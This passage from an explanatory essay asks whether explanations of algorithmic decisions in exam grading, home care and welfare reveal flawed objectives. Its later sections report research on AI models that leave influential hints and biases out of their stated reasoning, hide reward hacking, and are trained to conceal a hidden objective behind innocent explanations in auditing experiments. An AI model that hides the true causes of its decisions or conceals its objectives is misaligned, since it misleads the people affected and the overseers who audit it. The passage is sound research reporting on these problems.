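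For most A-level classes, Ofqual's model started with the school's grades in that subject from the previous three years. It adjusted them for differences between the earlier results of the current pupils and those of previous pupils, then assigned the grades according to the teachers' ranking of the class. It gave more weight to teachers' proposed grades in small classes and used only those grades in very small ones.

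The objection followed almost directly from the aim. An outstanding pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade might be unable to get one, however well she could have done in an exam. Pupils and teachers could see this without knowing how the model had treated any particular person, and critics raised such concerns before the results came out on 13 August. About 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed, and on 17 August the government agreed to let pupils have the teachers' grades where these were higher.

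Publication therefore made the fault easy to describe, but it didn't stop the system. The system was stopped only after thousands of pupils received disappointing results and could compare the model's grades with their teachers'. Pupils received only a grade, but an explanation of a single decision could also have exposed the fault. "Your school ranked you first, and the highest grade available to your class was a B" would have revealed the objective, because the past distribution of grades directly limited the result.

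In 2018, Missouri's Medicaid agency published a draft of a new algorithm for deciding who could receive care at home. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) describes how lawyers, care providers and technical specialists tested the draft before it took effect and projected that more than half of current recipients would lose their care. After they negotiated with the agency, the final version removed far fewer people. The problem was found without any recipient having to lose care and work out why. The fault was largely in the algorithm's eligibility threshold, and anyone with the draft and enough sample cases could measure the threshold's effect.

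Amsterdam went further than most cities in making a system explainable, and its case shows the difference between a biased model and a disputed purpose. The system, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported on it in 2025. The city chose an interpretable model from the same family as the pneumonia model with the asthma fault, so it could give reasons for each score. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender.

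Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. City staff found this by comparing errors across groups, and the city abandoned the project. An explanation of one applicant's result, based on factors such as her assets and past claims, couldn't have shown her how often the model was wrong about other women.

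The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients in Amsterdam, made the more basic objection that applicants shouldn't be treated as potential cheats. Its members could raise this objection as soon as they heard what the system was for, and a perfectly accurate, unbiased model would not have resolved it. They disagreed with the city's purpose, which the model's objective might have matched exactly, so they weren't complaining about a specification error.

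### The search for a recent individual success

There appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 in which an explanation of a decision about one person led an organisation to correct its system's objective. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling of 2025 strengthened the right to an explanation, but it concerned what the firm had to disclose and did not address the objective of its score.

An ongoing dispute in Nebraska comes closer. In 2025 the state introduced an assessment called interRAI, from the same organisation as the Arkansas instrument, to set funding for people with disabilities. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes Doug Straub, a 45-year-old man who can't speak or move independently and needs help to keep his breathing tube clear. The new assessment moved him from the "high" tier of need to the "intermediate" one, which cut the funding for his day programme by about half.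 He used to have his own aide and now shares one with two other people.

His father appealed, as had 237 other families by the end of January 2026. The state decides the appeals itself and hadn't reversed any decisions. Families said the assessments contained inaccuracies, so some of their complaints may concern data errors rather than the way the tool sets funding. The state replied that 717 more people had gained access to services since the change. That doesn't answer a complaint about Doug Straub's tier, but the number of people who lost funding doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong.

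By September nearly 900 people had lost funding (KFF Health News, *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities*, 2026). By then the state had hired a consultancy, Alvarez & Marsal, to review the assessment (Dunker, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*, 2026). The Disability Alliance of Nebraska has called for the state to help people with reduced funding while the review continues (Reyes, *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives*, 2026). If the consultants find that the tool measures the wrong thing, families' complaints will have helped to start the inquiry that found it. But hundreds of families complained, and no single appeal had succeeded by January.

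The clearest evidence about the aims of Nebraska's officials came from minutes of meetings between the state's Medicaid agency and consultants who were building an algorithm to decide eligibility for home care. Osman and colleagues obtained the minutes through records requests. The consultants offered to adjust the algorithm, if the state wished, so that fewer current recipients would qualify. One of them called the idea of clear-cut eligibility a myth. A refused applicant could read an accurate account of her answers without learning that the cut-off had been negotiable.

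### The cases side by side

| Case | What the system calculated | What people learned from it | Who found the fault | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care management, United States | Next year's medical spending, in place of need | Obermeyer and colleagues describe no notice to patients | University researchers | Scores compared with the health records of nearly 50,000 patients |
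| Home care, Arkansas | One of 23 groups, each with fixed hours | Their new hours, without specific reasons until a court intervened | Jacobs's lawyers and the algorithm's inventor | Two calculations for the same woman |
| Disability budgets, Idaho | An annual budget | A budget based on an inventory of needs, by a secret formula | ACLU lawyers | Evidence from a lawsuit about the state's data |
| Robodebt, Australia | Debts, often from averaged annual income | A mismatch in income, with no clear account of averaging | Recipients, tribunal members and lawyers | Actual pay, the averaging method and benefits law |
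| Exam grades, England | Grades in line with each school's past results | A grade, alongside a public aim | Pupils, teachers and outside critics | The published aim and the teachers' grades |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Which welfare applications to investigate | The model could give reasons for each score | City staff found the bias, and recipients' representatives contested the purpose | Errors compared across groups, and the announced purpose |

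Individuals had the greatest effect in the Arkansas and Robodebt cases, whose faults least resemble a wrong target variable. Jacobs could prove a misclassification by running the right formula, and Amato could prove her real income. A Black patient with five chronic conditions had no equivalent proof, because the right formula predicted spending and would have given her the same low score.

### What these cases can't tell

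Somebody exposed each of these systems, so they can't show how often wrong objectives occur or how often explanations reveal them. Researchers seldom get the access needed to find out. Osman and colleagues describe requests to all 50 American states for records about home-care algorithms. Fewer than half of the states supplied any, and the researchers could examine the actual algorithms in only five.

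Faults that cause sudden, visible losses are more likely to come to light than others. In Arkansas, Idaho and Nebraska, people lost care they already had. Jacobs could compare her new 35 hours with her previous 46, and she knew that her dementia hadn't improved. A woman applying for the first time would have had no earlier figure to compare with 35. Large, sudden cuts also bring people together and attract lawyers, whereas people who have been passed over for twenty years because of a system's target have no particular event to prompt a complaint.

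There is also a bias in the other direction, because successful corrections may go unreported. An employer who receives a complaint about a strange reason for rejection might realise that the model predicts the wrong thing and fix it privately, leaving no judgment or news report. The lack of a published example from 2025 or 2026 is therefore weak evidence that individual explanations never lead to such corrections, though it does count against the idea that they routinely do.

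The doubtful target was common in at least one industry. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used health algorithms, which judged all of them by how accurately they predicted cost. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. To calculate how often explanations expose such a target, someone would have to choose deployed systems at random, compare each system's target with an independent measure of what it was meant to represent, and check whether the people affected had noticed anything wrong from their letters.

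## Language models that explain their own decisions

The systems in these cases produced scores, groups or grades, and people or separate programs had to explain them. A *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write a decision and the reasons for it in the same reply. Suppose the home-care office replaces its scoring model with a language model. A clerk pastes in an applicant's file and the office's instructions, and the model writes, "Refuse. The applicant lives with her son, who can help with washing and meals." This is easier to read than a list of principal reasons, and it seems to come directly from the system that made the decision.

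The sentence about the son has a weaker link to the decision than a counterfactual, which reports a change that actually reversed the model's output. The sentence is more output from the model, and it can fit the decision perfectly without describing what caused the decision.

Many language models write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model produces each word from all the words before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer, unlike reasons written after the decision. But something in the file might influence both the reasoning and the answer without appearing in the text. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it accurately states the factors that influenced the answer, which is much the same property as fidelity in other explanations.

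### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by changing one factor in a question and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, they look for that factor in the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that these features systematically influenced the answers but never appeared in the reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hint in the question, although the hint had affected its answer.

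In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to two *reasoning models*, which developers train specifically to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete.

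Another of their results is closer to the problem of a wrong objective. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more common. If the program rewards the wrong answers, the model learns to produce those. Chen and colleagues examined models that learned to rely more on hints because doing so earned reward, a fault known as *reward hacking*. The models' reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that the hints went unmentioned even though nobody had trained the models against a monitor that read their reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers made the reasoning more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

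Results from 2026 are more varied. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Some of the variation between studies may come from how researchers identify acknowledgements, since three ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

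How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. Young reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A refused applicant can't tell which kind of influence affected her case, so she can learn little from a model's average rate about whether her own letter mentions it.

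*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test is too strict, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This objection is reasonable if faithfulness only requires that the written steps helped produce the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed, and found that models varied widely in how much they relied on the written reasoning. But an applicant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know about the factor that changed it, even if every step she was shown also played a part.

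### Hiring and loan decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring decisions rather than exam questions with planted hints. They took real CVs from IT workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every version of the instructions told the model not to discriminate.

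With short, simple instructions, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%.

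The models' written reasons showed none of this. Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications from three commercial models for keywords and had another model read them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10% to 11%. Changing the demographic signal reversed its decision for 63 CVs, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases.

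In all 63 cases, the same CV with a different name got the opposite answer. A counterfactual would therefore have exposed the bias, even though the model's stated reasons concealed it.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that faithfulness depends on how much the task requires written reasoning. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without working through it in writing, but it can easily accept or reject a CV and produce a respectable reason either way. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern for reward hacking, which models often reveal in their reasoning when it takes many steps and omit when it is simple. Screening applicants for a job, a loan or home care is mostly the simple kind of task. However, Karvonen and Marks's experiment left out parts of real hiring, including detailed job descriptions.

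Race and gender are also the first factors anyone would think to check. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for less obvious ones. A language model reads a few sample applications and proposes factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the program creates pairs of applications that differ only in that factor, then counts how often the decision flips in each direction. It reports a hidden influence if the flips go significantly more one way than the other and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

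They ran the program on seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found the familiar influences of gender, race and religion, and others that earlier manual studies hadn't covered, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing. In the hiring task, QwQ-32B favoured candidates fluent in Spanish by 4 percentage points, usually without citing the language, while the other six models cited it too often for the program to classify it as hidden.

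The paper's clearest example is two versions of a loan application that differ only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed between versions.

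A rejected applicant would have learned that her debts were too high for her income, and she could have checked the figure and found it correct. Only somebody with both versions could have seen that the model had accepted the same figure for another applicant. But an effect of 3.7 points leaves most decisions unchanged, so for most applicants religion would not have been the missing reason.

These experiments concern inputs to the models' decisions and did not test the models' objectives. Some of the inputs may be legitimate. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair, and good English may well matter for a particular job.

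### A model trained to pursue the wrong objective

A chatbot's objective can go wrong in much the same way as the home-care office's. Developers commonly train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Its score is a proxy for what people want, and a chatbot may learn to raise the score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately built a model with a wrong objective. They first trained it on artificial documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams, who didn't know the objective, tried to find it.

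Three of the teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its internal activity and search its training data, and all three succeeded. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. That team could question the model as much as it liked, which is far more than an applicant can usually do. The data were so useful because they described the biases directly.

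In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model and tested whether questioning could reveal its objective. An automated questioner often got the model to describe its objective before the final stage of training, which taught concealment, but almost never afterwards.

In one of their test conversations, the questioner is in much the same position as an applicant who notices something odd in her letter. The model had explained photosynthesis, given a probability in two formats and finished by recommending documentaries. The questioner remarked on the two formats and said the recommendations felt tacked on. Before the concealment training, the model replied that reward models favour both habits. After the training, it replied that it found the format helpful and that the recommendations were valuable for anyone interested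 in a subject. A single strange answer prompted the right question, but the trained model gave an innocent explanation that the questioner could not check.

Automated investigators also struggled with the original model. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers gave AI agents the same kinds of tools as the human teams. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and many agents pooling their results found it 42% of the time. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were both key to success.

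*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of what conversation alone can reveal. The researchers trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as excessive flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to disclose it when asked. An automated investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time. With the best additional tool, which tried many different prompts, this rose to 58.0%. The investigator did well on behaviours like flattery, which appeared in ordinary answers. It had long conversations and ten guesses at the end, and it counted as successful if any guess was right.

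In these tests, unlike in the earlier study, examining a model's internal activity helped less than the best prompting tools. The result depended on how the researchers trained the behaviour into the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions whether findings about planted behaviours carry over to those that arise naturally.

This evidence can also be read more hopefully, because the home-care office has no particular reason to train its model to conceal anything, and the replicated model did describe its objective before its concealment training. But that model had already been trained on documents that described the biases, so it had a description to draw on. To describe its aim, a model that learned only from the office's past decisions would have to put into words something it had picked up from examples.

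### Reports of trained-in decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can do this. They invented 100 characters who each faced a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between apartments that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He preferred whichever apartment had the higher total

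$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\,o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is his weight for attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the apartment's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale.

Researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights behind those choices. They then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't see any of their own choices when they answered, and they couldn't guess the weights from common sense because the weights were random.

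The table gives correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights the model learned and the characters' weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights it reported and weights it had learned | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original model and the weights the trained model had learned | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and learned weights, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
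| Reported and actual weights for new characters, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reported and actual weights for new characters, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The reports contained real information, since the original models did little better than chance. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and even 0.74 leaves 45% unexplained. An applicant relying on such a report could easily be misled about any one factor. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.8, which is not much higher than the trained models' results.

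The last two rows matter because nobody had trained the models' preferences for the new characters. To choose a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, the models had to use whatever weights they already had. Training in accurate reporting helped here too, which suggests it could help with weights that nobody chose deliberately. The researchers haven't tested other kinds of internal process.

Models can sometimes also report broader tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Such a tendency is closer to an objective, since a lender's attitude to risk helps determine its error costs and threshold. Training may also make models more open about hidden objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to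 make factual errors and then admit them, and found that the models became more likely to disclose hidden objectives when questioned.

Researchers disagree about how models produce accurate reports. Models may examine their own internal states, or training on the choices may also have taught them a matching self-description, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that current evidence doesn't establish that models examine their internal states. In one kind of experiment, models had seemed to read those states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input performed equally well. In another, models had seemed to notice when researchers altered their internal activity, but Singh and colleagues found that four models often reported such alterations when only the wording of the prompt was unusual.

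*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from the first one's behaviour did. But models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Whether a model truly introspects matters to an applicant only because it affects whether the model's report is right. If the model relies on a stored self-description instead, that description could easily go out of date when the office retrains the model or changes its instructions. Nobody could then count on the report without checking it against the model's decisions, as Plunkett and colleagues did with thousands of choices.

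Plunkett and colleagues asked their models how heavily they weighted each attribute. They did not test whether a model could report that its training examples were a poor guide to what people need. Even a perfect report of the weights would not be enough for someone like the man refused under the diagnosis rule, because he needed an outside standard to judge the weights against.

### One answer and one rationale

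An applicant refused by a language model usually sees even less than the readers in these studies. Companies often hide the chain of thought and show users only the final answer, perhaps with a short rationale. When Young searched for keywords that acknowledged a hint, he found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. Some of the gap may exist simply because final answers are shorter, but the applicant misses the information either way. The rates for chains of thought therefore probably overstate what the applicant's letter would reveal.

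Newer models do not necessarily give more revealing reasons for their decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The hiring and loan experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how faithfully the strongest models of late 2026 would explain such decisions.

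Asking the model for further explanation takes little effort and may produce a useful lead. If the home-care model's explanation listed past visits as a major factor, a caseworker could test this by changing the number of visits in the file and running the model again. Running each version several times would be safer, since a language model can give different answers to the same file. The same test would be worth doing if the explanation described past visits as hardly relevant. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure an organisation "actually applied", and a model's own account doesn't establish what that procedure was without such a check.

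An office that uses a general-purpose language model may have no target variable, because it never trained the model on its records. Part of the objective is then in the instructions that staff wrote. In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, the instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates was a threshold in plain English, which candidates would not normally see. If the home-care office's instructions read "Give priority to applicants who are likely to use the most hours", the frail man's daughter could recognise the mistake from that sentence alone. The office could send her the instructions without understanding how the model works. They wouldn't reveal what the developer had rewarded during training, which the office itself might not know.
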